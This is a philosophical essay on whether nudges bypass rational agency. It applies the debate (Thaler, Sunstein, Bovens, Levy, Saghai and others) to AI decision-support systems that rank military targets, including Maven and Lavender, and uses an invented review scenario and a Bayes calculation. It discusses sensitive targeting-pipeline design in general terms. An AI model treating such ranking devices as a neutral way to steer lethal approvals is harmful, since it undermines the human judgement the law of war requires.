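# Do Nudges Bypass Rational Agency? The Argument Applied to Machine-Arranged Target Lists

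## Nudges and machine-arranged target lists

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices without removing any option or making any much harder or more expensive to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and governments have since used nudges to raise pension saving, recruit organ donors and slow drivers down. Philosophers have debated for almost as long whether nudging respects people's capacity to reason. Armed forces have begun to use software that sorts satellite images, drone video and other data into lists of possible targets, which an officer approves or rejects. These lists have an order, make some entries stand out more than others, and have a default outcome if the officer changes nothing. Cafeterias and pension forms, which the literature on nudging first focused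 on, have the same features.

### What a nudge is

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of the "choice architecture" that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives" (quoted in Schmidt and Engelen, 2020, *The ethics of nudging*). Choice architecture is the way options are presented to someone who has to choose: what the person sees, in what order, with what emphasis and with what default. A ban is therefore not a nudge, and neither is a sugar tax, because it changes a price. Schmidt and Engelen also exclude a leaflet that merely gives information, partly because it raises none of the ethical worries that critics have about nudges.

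Defaults, ordering and salience are the three devices that matter for what follows. A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. When an employer enrols new staff in a savings plan and lets them leave, many stay enrolled. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic* attributes much of this to inertia, since people keep the default "even if a change is ridiculously simple to make". Ordering works through sequence, as when a cafeteria manager decides which dishes customers reach first. Salience is how much something on display draws attention, and a cafeteria that moves its apples to eye level sells more apples. The effects tend to be modest. Schmidt and Engelen would count a ten per cent rise in apple eating as a success, even though most customers would not change what they eat.

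Libertarian paternalism is the view that institutions may steer people toward what those people would judge better for themselves, provided they stay free to choose otherwise. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, defended the term against the charge that it contradicts itself. They argued that people's preferences are often ill-formed, and that default rules, framing and starting points will affect choices whatever anyone intends. An institution that has to lay out options therefore cannot avoid influencing choices, and they thought it more useful to ask which influence to have. Their cafeteria manager could arrange the food to make customers better off, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them ill. They doubted that anyone would advocate the last two.

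The argument shows that some arrangement is unavoidable, but not that a deliberate arrangement is innocent. Schmidt and Engelen concede that worries about manipulation and abuse of power apply to intentional nudges in a way they do not apply to accidental layouts. They also point out, fairly, that private companies design most of the alternatives on purpose. Very little in a target list is accidental, because somebody wrote the rule that sorts it.

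Not every nudge is paternalist. An opt-out system for organ donation benefits the recipients, and painted lines on a dangerous bend protect other drivers as well as the one who slows down. This matters for target lists, which are not arranged for the good of the officers who read them.

### Fast and slow thinking

The usual explanation of why nudges work divides thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast, automatic and largely unconscious, as when a driver brakes at a red light or a shopper reaches for the nearest loaf. System 2 is slow and conscious, and people use it to deliberate, justify what they do and weigh reasons, as when they compare two mortgages. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the labels in 2011. On the common account, nudges work mostly through System 1. This readily leads to the bypass objection, which charges that nudges produce choices without engaging the chooser's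 capacity to weigh reasons.

A nudge that works through fast thinking does not necessarily bypass rational agency. Schmidt and Engelen call the two-systems theory controversial and probably oversimplified, though still a useful place to start. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer leads a rival research programme on quick rules of thumb that serve people well in the settings where they use them, so fast thinking need not be irrational. An experienced analyst who recognises a decoy at a glance is presumably thinking both fast and well. Some nudges also engage both systems, so a device that catches the eye automatically may still prompt reflection. A seat-belt alarm, for example, seizes attention, and the driver then thinks about the belt. Hansen and Jespersen, whose distinction Schmidt and Engelen adopt, call these "type 2" nudges and those that rely mostly on automatic reactions "type 1".

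### From sensor to approval

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers officers information or recommendations but does not itself use force. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish systems that filter and flag information, systems that forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and systems that recommend actions, which can include nominating targets. One product may do all three. A candidate target is a person or object that such a system has put forward for possible attack, and the reviewing officer is whoever approves or rejects it, whatever their rank or title.

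The process begins with more sensor data than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that one US command's targeting software drew on 179 data sources in 2024. These sources can include video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

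The next steps are detection and classification, in which a computer-vision model marks the places in an image that seem to contain something of interest and labels each one. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the targeting officer Christopher Chabrier-Montijo lists some of the labels his US Army corps used: missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and surface vessels. Analysts accept or reject individual detections, and developers use these decisions to improve the model. When the target is a person, the system uses data about behaviour, and may flag someone because their movements and contacts resemble those of people already under suspicion.

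Classifiers of this kind normally produce a confidence score, a number for how strongly the data fit the label. An early example applied to people is Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme. It reportedly drew on phone records from Pakistan and gave high scores to people whose travel and calls looked like those of couriers for terrorist groups (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). The scores informed drone strikes, though they were probably only one part of the process of identifying targets.

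The next step is to apply a threshold, the score below which a detection does not go forward. Raising it excludes more real launchers, and lowering it lets more lorries onto the list. This is the first default in the process, because the software has to start with some value, and that value stays in place until somebody changes it. The reviewing officer may never see it.

A good deal of human judgement also goes into the list at this stage, before the officer who must approve an entry looks at it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which followed the corps's exercises, gives the sequence as finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out the unlawful ones, prioritising the rest, assigning them to firing units and firing. In Chabrier-Montijo's account, the staff vet detections against selection standards and a list of high-payoff targets that the commander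 has already approved.

A system can rank targets by importance, urgency, confidence or time of arrival, and each rule can put a different candidate at the top. Blanchard and Bruun observe that software for prioritising targets influences which ones its user sees and focuses on. The officer may then see a second ranking. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or guns available for a given strike.

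The display is the main source of salience. On the screens that Nadibaidze and colleagues describe, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones. Designers can also tailor the display to its user. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, give the example of an artillery planner who sees likely threats, their priority and a suggested unit to engage them. They also want users to be able to build their own dashboards. The choice architect may then be a programmer, a commander or the officer at the screen, so the picture of an outsider steering an unsuspecting chooser fits some cases much better than others.

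In the last step, the software sends the request up the chain of command for someone to approve or reject. A default can enter again here if an entry arrives already selected and the officer only has to confirm it.

### Maven, Lavender and language models

Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, mainly generates targets, matches munitions with them and assesses the damage after a strike (Defense One, 2026). CSIS credits it with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported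 that Lavender, an Israeli system, scored residents of Gaza by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and so produced lists of men to attack. The Israeli military disputed this and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites the report as a sign that AI can serve as a "permission structure" for killing.

These are different machines, and a criticism of one may not apply to the other. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make this point about military software in general in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Misjudging whether an object is a radar is a different kind of error from misjudging whether a man is a fighter. They do, however, raise one worry about decision-support systems as a class, that framing effects may undermine careful judgement.

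Language models add a new way of ranking targets. In March 2026 a US defence official said that generative AI might rank lists of targets, with humans vetting the result. Other accounts from the same year treat this as existing practice. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude together with Maven to prioritise targets in Iran and Venezuela. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could use the pair to generate lists by category, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. By June, the headline of Tucker (2026) was *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. An officer can ask whether "nearest first" is a sensible rule, but it is much harder to say what rule a language model has followed when it places one target above another.

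### An invented example

These arguments are easier to test on a fixed case. The one used here is invented and does not depict Maven, Lavender or any other real system. A decision-support system registers 200 detections, and its threshold leaves 12 candidate targets. The reviewing officer's screen shows 5 of them in ranked order, with the other 7 further down. The first is pre-selected, so an officer who confirms without changing anything approves that target. The officer has 10 minutes.

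An officer with ten minutes to review 12 candidates has an average of 50 seconds for each. An officer who never scrolls has two minutes for each of the 5 on screen, while one who spends four minutes on the top entry and then looks at all the others has about 33 seconds for each of them. Neither spends any time on the 188 detections below the threshold. This pace is plausible. Probasco writes that army leaders hope for units that make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, and reports from Gaza describe individual reviews shorter than 50 seconds.

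If the officer can scroll down, deselect the first entry and lower the threshold, the system has removed no option, and the default, the ranking and the highlighting may all literally meet the definition of a nudge. Whether they meet it in substance depends on how much time and effort those steps take for someone with 10 minutes.

The law of war binds the people who plan and approve an attack, whatever the software displays. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify targets and to choose means and methods of attack that minimize harm to civilians.

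Public debate tends to ask whether a human still makes the final decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula calls the difference between AI that supports the sequence from finding a target to striking it and AI that controls that sequence "the critical distinction". The literature on nudging gives some reason to think this distinction is too coarse, since a cafeteria manager controls nobody but can still change what people eat by rearranging the food. The question is whether defaults, ordering and salience leave the reviewing officer weighing the reasons for and against an attack, or lead the officer to approve it in some other way. Most arguments for nudging were made with choices like pensions and lunches in mind, so we need to ask whether each still holds when the choice is whom or what to strike.

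## What it means for an influence to bypass reason

The bypass objection draws mainly on three texts. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, observed that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges cause people to choose something without being reasons to choose it. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), whose essay Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes at length, described what the person loses, which is control over their own evaluations and deliberation. For Martin Wilkinson, a political theorist who published a paper on nudging and manipulation in 2013, the wrong lies in one person's wish to control another by underhand means. Together their claims make an argument of five steps:

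1. People govern their own lives when they choose for reasons, and others respect them as agents by offering them reasons.
2. A nudge changes what people choose by some other means, such as inertia or inattention.
3. So the choice reflects the tactics of whoever arranged the options, and not only the chooser's own evaluation of them.
4. Someone who arranges the options in order to get this result puts their own judgement in place of the chooser's.
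5. Therefore deliberate nudging takes away some of people's control over their choices, even when every option stays open.

Being able to opt out doesn't answer this argument. Hausman and Welch compare a law that punishes drivers for not wearing seat belts with an imaginary government that flashes "Brush your teeh!" on television too briefly for anyone to notice. The law limits freedom, but a driver who reluctantly buckles up has still weighed the fine and made a decision. The flashed message, if such messages worked, would leave viewers all their options but take away their control over how they decide. Hausman and Welch think the message might be the greater threat to liberty.

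None of these writers concludes that all nudging is wrong. Hausman and Welch accept some paternalistic laws. Wilkinson accepts road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster than they are, because he thinks the manipulation, if it is one, is tiny and saves lives. Others reject the argument's second step. The philosopher Neil Levy, for example, holds that nudges themselves give people reasons.

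Critics who say that an influence bypasses reason may be making any of at least four charges: that it works through automatic processes, that the process behind it does not respond to reasons, that the person cannot easily notice and resist it, or that the influencer fails to treat the person as a reasoner.

### Automatic processes

On the most literal reading, an influence bypasses reason when it works through fast, automatic thinking, without deliberation. The apple at eye level fits this description better than the seat-belt alarm. The philosopher Yashar Saghai preferred the term "shallow" processes, meaning quick, undemanding ones that stop short of full deliberation. Some of these still involve a little thought. For example, a campaign on Montana campuses accurately told students that 81 per cent of them had four or fewer drinks a week. A student who reads this does think about drinking,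 but the campaign largely directs that thinking.

Experiments give the literal reading less support than either side of the debate assumed. *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) reviews studies that put people under time pressure, distracted them or wore down their self-control. These conditions should make nudges stronger if nudges work by catching people when they are not thinking, but most of the studies found no increase. A default that steered people towards energy-saving fittings for a new flat kept its effect even when the experimenters told them to deliberate. Defaults did weaken when people first spelled out their preferences or listed the good points of the other option. Few of the experiments prompted people to reflect, so there is much less evidence about careful thought than about hurried thought.

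There is also a problem of principle, because automatic thinking can serve people well, as when a driver brakes at a red light. Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, rejects the simple version of the objection partly because all human reasoning depends on non-rational processes, and it would be odd to try to remove them from every choice. A strict standard also leaves out familiar forms of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that guilt trips and exaggerated promises are manipulative, though they do not cut out deliberation in the way people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising would. The important question seems to be whether a process, fast or slow, gives the right answer for the right kind of reason.

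### Processes that do not track reasons

A mental process is reasons-responsive if its output would change when the relevant reasons changed. The driver's braking passes this test, since the same driver goes on when the light is green. Bovens gives buying a car radio as an example that fails it. People buying a new car readily add an expensive radio, but few would pay the same price for the same radio if it became available only the next day. When somebody points out the inconsistency, buyers tend to correct it, either by refusing the radio at the dealer's or by deciding that it is worth buying the day after. Bovens takes this as a sign that they had been acting on a rule they could not endorse. He finds the same fault in taking the first dish in a line because it comes first.

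Reasons-responsiveness comes in degrees. In one study that de Ridder and colleagues describe, people's thirst and concern for health determined what size of soda they chose, with or without a nudge. In another, moving wholewheat bread to a handier place in the shop had no effect, presumably because customers bought their usual bread. De Ridder and colleagues hypothesize that nudges have most effect on people who are ambivalent or indifferent, and little on those with strong preferences either way. Most of the studies behind this hypothesis concern simple matters such as snacks and hotel towels. If they are right, a default mainly influences people who have not yet formed a view.

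Two philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia define manipulation in terms of reasons, without the idea of bypassing. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which can happen while the person's rationality is fully at work. Massimo Renzo adds that a manipulator may lead someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. An officer who approves a real missile launcher because it was at the top of the target list has approved the right target for the wrong reason, and would also have approved a school bus in that position.

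It is hard to say in general which reasons count, because a person's own goals, the evidence, morality and the law can conflict. But for a candidate target, the relevant reasons are fairly clear. They include what the object is, how strong the evidence for that is, who is nearby and what destroying it would achieve. The target's position on the screen is not such a reason, although the rule that produced the ranking may carry information about some of these factors.

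### Noticing and resisting

Thaler and Sunstein require a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid, but they admit that they have no clear definition of "easily avoided". Saghai fills this gap by arguing that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if the person keeps at least the options they had before and can easily refuse to go along with it. Moving the cake to the back of the counter meets the first condition, but taking it off the menu does not. Saghai calls the second condition "substantial noncontrol". Influences fall on a scale of control from rational persuasion to coercion, and they are substantially noncontrolling if they are close enough to persuasion. Influences that people can resist only with real effort do not meet this condition.

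Saghai then says what it takes to be able to resist easily:

- The person has the capacity to become aware of the pressure.
- The person has the capacity to inhibit the propensity that the pressure triggers, as when a customer stops a hand that is already moving towards the apple.
- Neither the influence nor the circumstances significantly undermine the relatively effortless use of these two capacities.

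When a policy affects many people, the standard is what an average member of the group can do without unusual skills. A campaign aimed at the general public has to meet this standard even if its misleading statistic might not fool a mathematician. Saghai's example of an influence that fails the standard is a television advertisement for a medicine, in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can attend to the voice if they try hard enough. Saghai calls an influence like this a "behavioural prod". It leaves every option in place and uses the same techniques as a nudge, but it controls people more.

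The condition about circumstances is the hardest for military software to meet. Time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, a heavy mental load and submission to perceived authority typically weaken people's ability to notice and inhibit an influence. An officer with 10 minutes to review 12 candidate targets may face most of these at once. That officer may therefore not be able to easily resist a pre-selected option that anyone could reject at home, and only evidence about officers can settle whether they can.

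Saghai's test also assumes that the person already has some basis for resisting the influence. If an influence creates a preference where the person had none, and none would have followed from what they already wanted or believed, it makes little sense to ask whether they could have refused if they had wanted to. Saghai does not class such influences as nudges. An officer usually has no opinion about a particular lorry until the software puts it on the list, but could form one from standing commitments, such as attacking only military objectives and sparing civilians. Working out what those commitments imply about one lorry takes time, which the officer may not have.

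These conditions concern capacities, so a nudge can meet them even if hardly anyone notices it. Bovens similarly requires that people be able to spot a particular instance of an influence as it occurs, which he distinguishes from a government announcing that it uses that type of influence. If a government announced that it used subliminal images, viewers would still be unable to catch one without special equipment, but a watchful customer can see that someone has put the fruit first. Bovens may require only that this be possible in principle, because he expects nudges to work best "in the dark" and a notice beside the counter would weaken them.

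Later evidence counts against that expectation. According to de Ridder and colleagues, many people do not notice nudges unless prompted, but telling them about the nudge, its purpose or how it works does not significantly reduce its effect. In one study, twice as many people kept the default after the experimenters told them about it, perhaps because they felt less deceived. Most of this research used defaults and hypothetical choices, so the findings may not apply to decisions with real consequences. Still, if an influence can work even after full disclosure, a warning on the screen would not by itself show that the officer is weighing reasons.

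Some philosophers, such as Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia contains a counterexample, a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent can hardly miss the pressure or its purpose, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative.

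### Treating people as reasoners

Nagging suggests that part of the complaint is about the influencer's attitude more than the mental process in the person influenced. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Gingerich quotes, finds "an element of insult" in nudging because the nudger uses other people's choosing as a mere means. Hausman and Welch also focus on the influencer's attitude. They grant that even an honest persuader may succeed through a soft smile or an air of authority, and that purely rational persuasion may be impossible, but they still see a large difference between trying to convince someone with facts and valid arguments and trying to take advantage of their inattention.

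For Wilkinson, whether a technique manipulates depends on what the nudger is trying to do, so the same technique can manipulate in one case and not in another. A government that imposes a cooling-off period on hire purchase may want to protect buyers from their impulses without caring whether they send the goods back, in which case it is not trying to control them. A government that says it will try nudging first and regulate if that fails clearly wants people to act in a certain way. If its method is also underhand, Wilkinson calls the result manipulation.

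Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft, thinks people can manipulate others without intending to control them. He understands manipulation as negligence, in which manipulators do not choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the person they influence. Suppose a programmer sorts candidate targets by confidence score because that was the easiest rule to code. The programmer does not manipulate the officer by Wilkinson's standard, because the programmer is not trying to control the officer, but may well do so by Klenk's, having given no thought to whether the order would help the officer see what counts for or against each attack.

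Gingerich ends with a narrower worry, about nudges that keep people from engaging directly with the reasons and values behind a decision that it is morally important for them to make themselves. He does not think governments have a general reason to avoid nudging, and he sees nothing troubling in a city changing the default among five health plans when most of its employees would pick one more or less at random. Approving an attack is much more likely than choosing a health plan to be a decision that people should make by engaging with the reasons themselves.

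### One pension default

An ordinary pension scheme shows that these charges need not apply together. An employer enrols new staff by default, sends each of them a letter about it, and lets anyone leave by ticking a box. One employee means to read the letter, never does, and is still a member ten years later.

She did not deliberate about staying, so the default worked automatically. Her staying also did not track reasons, since she would have stayed if the scheme had charged twice as much, and would have stayed out if the default had been the other way. But the default was easily resistible by Saghai's standard, because she could have left in any week of those ten years with a few minutes' effort, the letter explained how, and nobody hurried her.

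Whether the employer treated her as a reasoner depends on facts she may never learn. If the employer was content to let people with good reasons leave the scheme, Wilkinson would see no manipulation. If the employer wanted everyone in the scheme and chose the default because few people read such letters, the same form would be part of an attempt to control her. Her attitude to the nudge also matters. Wilkinson took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have been glad to be enrolled automatically. He thinks people who agree to a nudge keep their autonomy even if it manipulates them.

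A colleague may have read the letter and stayed because she took the default as her employer's advice, as some people seem to do. She faced the same default, but she deliberated and had a reason for staying. A critic who says the scheme bypasses reason and a defender who denies it could agree on every fact about both employees.

### Whether influence is avoidable

Whatever "bypass" means, defenders of nudging can reply with Sunstein and Thaler's point that some arrangement of options is unavoidable. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, adds that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture, and that nudges preserve this agency because they leave people free to choose. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, report Thaler and Sunstein's stronger view that this unavoidability makes the case against nudging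 a "literal non-starter."

Hausman and Welch concede that shaping a choice must be permissible where nobody can avoid shaping it. They also allow that a choice is arguably no less the person's own if the person would have been subject to similar foibles without the nudge. But they still distinguish deliberate from accidental shaping, because deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another" even when both would distort the choice equally.

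The Stanford Encyclopedia supports them with an analogy. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. The analogy refutes the claim that if something is bound to happen by accident, it is acceptable to do it on purpose. It is less convincing when applied to the cafeteria manager. Jones could have refrained from aiming, but the manager has to put something at eye level and, once aware that position matters, cannot place the dishes without knowing roughly how this will affect what customers choose. Drawing lots would remove the manager's intention, but customers would still take what was in front of them.

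Hausman and Welch more usefully suggest comparing how distorted people's decisions are with and without the arrangement. Subliminal advertising, if it worked, would make people worse at choosing for themselves than their ordinary carelessness does, while rearranging food may make them no worse. Hausman has since gone further toward defending nudges in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), which sets out to justify some paternalistic nudges while still describing them as relying on the mechanisms that cause people's flawed decisions.

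Influence is also easier to avoid with some devices than with others. Hausman and Welch mention "mandated choice", which makes people decide without pushing them towards any option. An employer can require new staff to say yes or no to the pension, and a designer can build a target list with nothing pre-selected. The list must still have a first entry, so some ordering is unavoidable. Highlighting falls in between, because the display has to mark a candidate target somehow but need not mark one more brightly than another. The defence that influence is unavoidable is therefore strong for ranking and weak for defaults.

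### Four questions for each device

For each meaning of "bypass", we can ask a question about a particular device on a reviewing officer's screen. If the answer is no, the device bypasses the officer's reason in that sense.

1. Does the officer's deliberate thinking play a part in how the device changes the decision?
2. Would the officer decide differently if the facts that count for or against the attack were different?
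3. Can an ordinary officer notice the influence and set it aside with little effort, in the time and conditions of a real review?
4. Did the people who designed the device choose it to help the officer see and weigh the reasons for and against the attack?

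## The reply that nudges give people reasons

The bypass objection assumes that a nudge changes what people choose without giving them a reason. Most defenders of nudging share that assumption, and reply that the environment will steer people anyway. Neil Levy used to give the same reply. In The Philosophers' Magazine, he recalls thinking that we had to get used to being partly rational agents and partly irrational objects that somebody would manipulate. He now thinks that both sides have a mistaken view of the mind. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental processes whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. If he is right, a reviewing officer who leans towards the top entry on a target list may be reasoning well.

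### Fast processes that reason

Levy defines a reason as a consideration that counts for or against doing or believing something. People respond to a reason appropriately when it moves them as much as it should, so that strong evidence makes them much more confident and weak evidence only slightly more. A reasoning mechanism is a mental process that has the function of producing such responses. It can fail to perform that function and still have it, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. A reasoning mechanism can be fast and unconscious under this definition, and Levy thinks the processes behind most nudges qualify.

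Ballot order looks like a counterexample to this reply. Candidates at the top of a ballot win slightly more votes because of their position. Australia requires citizens to vote and to number every candidate, and some simply number from top to bottom. One estimate puts these "donkey votes" at 0.7 per cent of the total, enough to decide some seats. Officials order the names alphabetically or by lot, so a candidate's position is no evidence of quality. The philosopher John Doris concludes that voters swayed by the order are not responding to reasons.

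Levy agrees that being listed first on a ballot is no reason to vote for a candidate. But he thinks voters who favor the first name probably take its position as an implicit recommendation, an explanation he borrows from Gigerenzer. In many other lists someone has put the best item first, and it is rational to follow recommendations, so the habit is generally sound but misleads people on ballots. The effect of ballot order is also strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, as we would expect if people rely on position when they have nothing better to go on. Levy explains the effects of defaults and framing in the same way.

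Levy makes a similar point about doctors. In 2005 Scott Aberegg and two colleagues described a patient to lung specialists, and 54 per cent said they would order a CT scan. Other specialists read that somebody had already ordered the scan, and 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias, because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy disagrees, since another doctor's decision is evidence about what the clinical facts support. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. On Levy's view, an officer who sees that software and an analyst have both put a lorry forward as a target has learned something relevant about the lorry.

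Levy also answers the worry about tired and hurried choosers. Critics cite research in which people rely more on rules of thumb when they are distracted or short of time, and infer that nudges exploit laziness, though most of the studies of nudges that de Ridder and colleagues reviewed found no such increase. Levy replies that people who can't assess a question properly are temporarily less expert, and less expert people should give more weight to advice. An officer with 10 minutes to assess 12 candidate targets therefore has a reason to rely on the software, but also has little time to check whether it is reliable enough to justify this.

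### Inflexible and out of date

People who call automatic processes unintelligent usually point out that they are inflexible. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould described knowing the right answer to a probability puzzle while a little voice in his head kept shouting the wrong one. Levy finds the same inflexibility in deliberate thought. Someone without scientific training may be unable to fault a climate sceptic's argument yet still know that its conclusion is false. In both cases, the person can decline to act on what seems compelling.

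The other complaint is that these processes suit the world in which humans evolved. Eating food at once made sense when nobody could store it, but spending a salary at once makes less sense. Levy accepts that this mismatch causes mistakes, but says that reflection also fails when people reason from bad information, such as false news. His remedy in both cases is better inputs. A bad default gives people a bad reason, much as a lie does, and leaving it in place when a better one is available can harm their autonomy more than changing it would. In *Nudges to reason*, a reply to Geoff Keeling, Levy (2017) accepts that nudges may threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways and circumstances, but he does not think this gives us particular grounds for concern about nudges.

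There is some evidence that fast judgement can be better than slow judgement. Expert handball players chose worse options when they had more time to think, and people asked to think about their reasons became less accurate at predicting basketball results. Levy admits that some of the related work, on unconscious thought, is controversial. Handball players see at once whether a pass has worked, while an officer may never learn who was in the lorry, so it isn't obvious that officers can acquire the same kind of skill.

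Some psychologists see nudged people much as Levy does. In *Nudges for people who think*, Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell (2025) describe people as trying to understand the situation in front of them, including what the person who arranged it intended. They reject the picture of humans as "cognitive misers" who avoid thinking whenever they can. When people don't choose as the designer hoped, they may see the choice differently or care less about it. This would explain why a nudge can work in one place and fail in another, though Szollosi and colleagues offer it more as a framework for future research than as a finding.

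The word "misfire" still raises a difficulty. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy's argument but thinks it needs a fuller account of the processes involved. A tobacco advertisement can make it salient that attractive people smoke, which is a bad reason to buy cigarettes. If every response to a bad reason counts as a reasoning mechanism misfiring, we need to know what would show that a process was not a reasoning mechanism. Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, had proposed testing whether the process regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. He allowed that it might do so only in the domain for which it evolved, and that the boundaries of a domain are often hard to draw. Humans did not evolve to read target lists, so we can't assume that a habit that serves people well in a shop will pass the test there.

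### More rational, by which standard?

In 2019 Andreas Schmidt, who co-wrote *The ethics of nudging*, went further and argued that nudges can make people more rational. Douglas explains in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* that Schmidt uses an "ecological" standard, on which a way of deciding is rational in an environment to the extent that it reliably achieves the person's ends there, given their psychology. Taking the first acceptable dish can be rational in a canteen that puts good food first and irrational in one that puts it last. A manager who moves the good food forward therefore makes the customers' decisions more rational without changing how they think.

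The word "reliably" matters here because a rational procedure must still serve the person's ends if circumstances change slightly. Suppose an officer approves entries from the top of the list down, and the ranking works well because only military lorries use a certain road. One morning families start fleeing along it in similar lorries. The officer's rule was ecologically rational the day before, but it may have depended on a fact that nobody was checking.

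Gigerenzer, who developed the idea of ecological rationality, uses it against Thaler and Sunstein. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), he objects to justifying nudges by people's lack of rationality, though not to nudging itself. He argues that this justification blames social problems on individual minds, draws attention away from institutions that exploit them, and suggests that education is hopeless. His programme teaches laypeople and experts better ways to represent risks. Ecological rationality therefore supports training officers to read a list just as much as it supports rearranging the list for them.

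Bart Engelen thinks much of this dispute comes from people using "rational" in different senses. Engelen (2019), in *Nudging and Rationality*, distinguishes four:

- Economists usually mean having consistent preferences and maximizing expected utility.
- Many philosophers mean having beliefs and preferences that are coherent and, on stricter versions, well informed.
- Psychologists who contrast fast and slow thinking often mean being reflective.
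- Others mean acting in a way that expresses what one cares about, as when a fan cheers for a team.

A choice is outcome-rational if it matches what good reasoning would have recommended, however the person reached it, and process-rational if the reasoning behind it was good. A reminder about a dentist's appointment may improve both. Smaller plates help people who want to eat less, but don't affect their reasoning. Engelen argues that most nudges are of this kind, because they reach people who were not deliberating anyway. On his account, a nudge damages someone's reasoning only if the person was acting on reasons, or plausibly could have been, and the nudge interfered.

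He adds that outcomes often matter more than processes, and not only for trivial choices. Like Wilkinson, he accepts road markings that slow drivers down, because they save lives. But the analogy with targeting is weak. Slowing down on a dangerous bend is right for almost every driver, so the designer can decide this in advance. Whether to approve a candidate target depends on facts that differ between entries and may change during the review, so the outcome will be good only if someone takes those facts into account when deciding. Reviewing officers are also there to weigh reasons, so Engelen's condition for a serious complaint is usually met.

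### When the cue goes with the reason

Levy has to show that people actually treat nudges as advice, not just that they could sensibly do so, and that there is advice for them to find. Douglas makes this point by distinguishing perceiving a recommendation from recognizing one. A woman might believe, whenever she sees a receipt on the pavement, that somebody dropped it to recommend the shop. Now and then she may be right, but she still doesn't recognize the recommendation, because she would have perceived one even if there were none.

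Douglas doubts that people who respond to salience do much better. Disclosing the purpose of a nudge usually leaves its effect about the same, as it did when Floor Kroese and colleagues moved healthy food to a more prominent position. Douglas argues that if customers were responding to the intention behind the arrangement, making that intention clear should have strengthened the effect. The inference isn't conclusive, because customers may have already assumed that the arrangement was well meant. A better test would be to tell some customers that a machine had placed the food at random. If they still favoured whatever was in front, they would be responding to the position alone.

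By the same test, a list gives an officer a reason to favour its top entries only if lawful targets are more likely than unlawful ones to appear there. The strength of that reason depends on how much more likely they are. The officer can work out what to believe using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose the software places some candidate targets in a top group, and that 90 per cent of lawful targets and 10 per cent of unlawful ones end up in it. These figures are invented, and "lawful" here simply means that the candidate really is a military objective, leaving proportionality aside. The officer also needs a prior, which is the probability that a candidate is lawful before the officer sees where it is on the list. The rule is then:

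P(lawful, given top) = P(top, given lawful) × P(lawful) ÷ P(top)

P(top) is the share of all candidates, lawful and unlawful, that reach the top group. With a prior of 30 per cent, this gives (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 0.27 ÷ 0.34, which is about 79 per cent. With a prior of 5 per cent, it gives 0.045 ÷ 0.14, or about 32 per cent.

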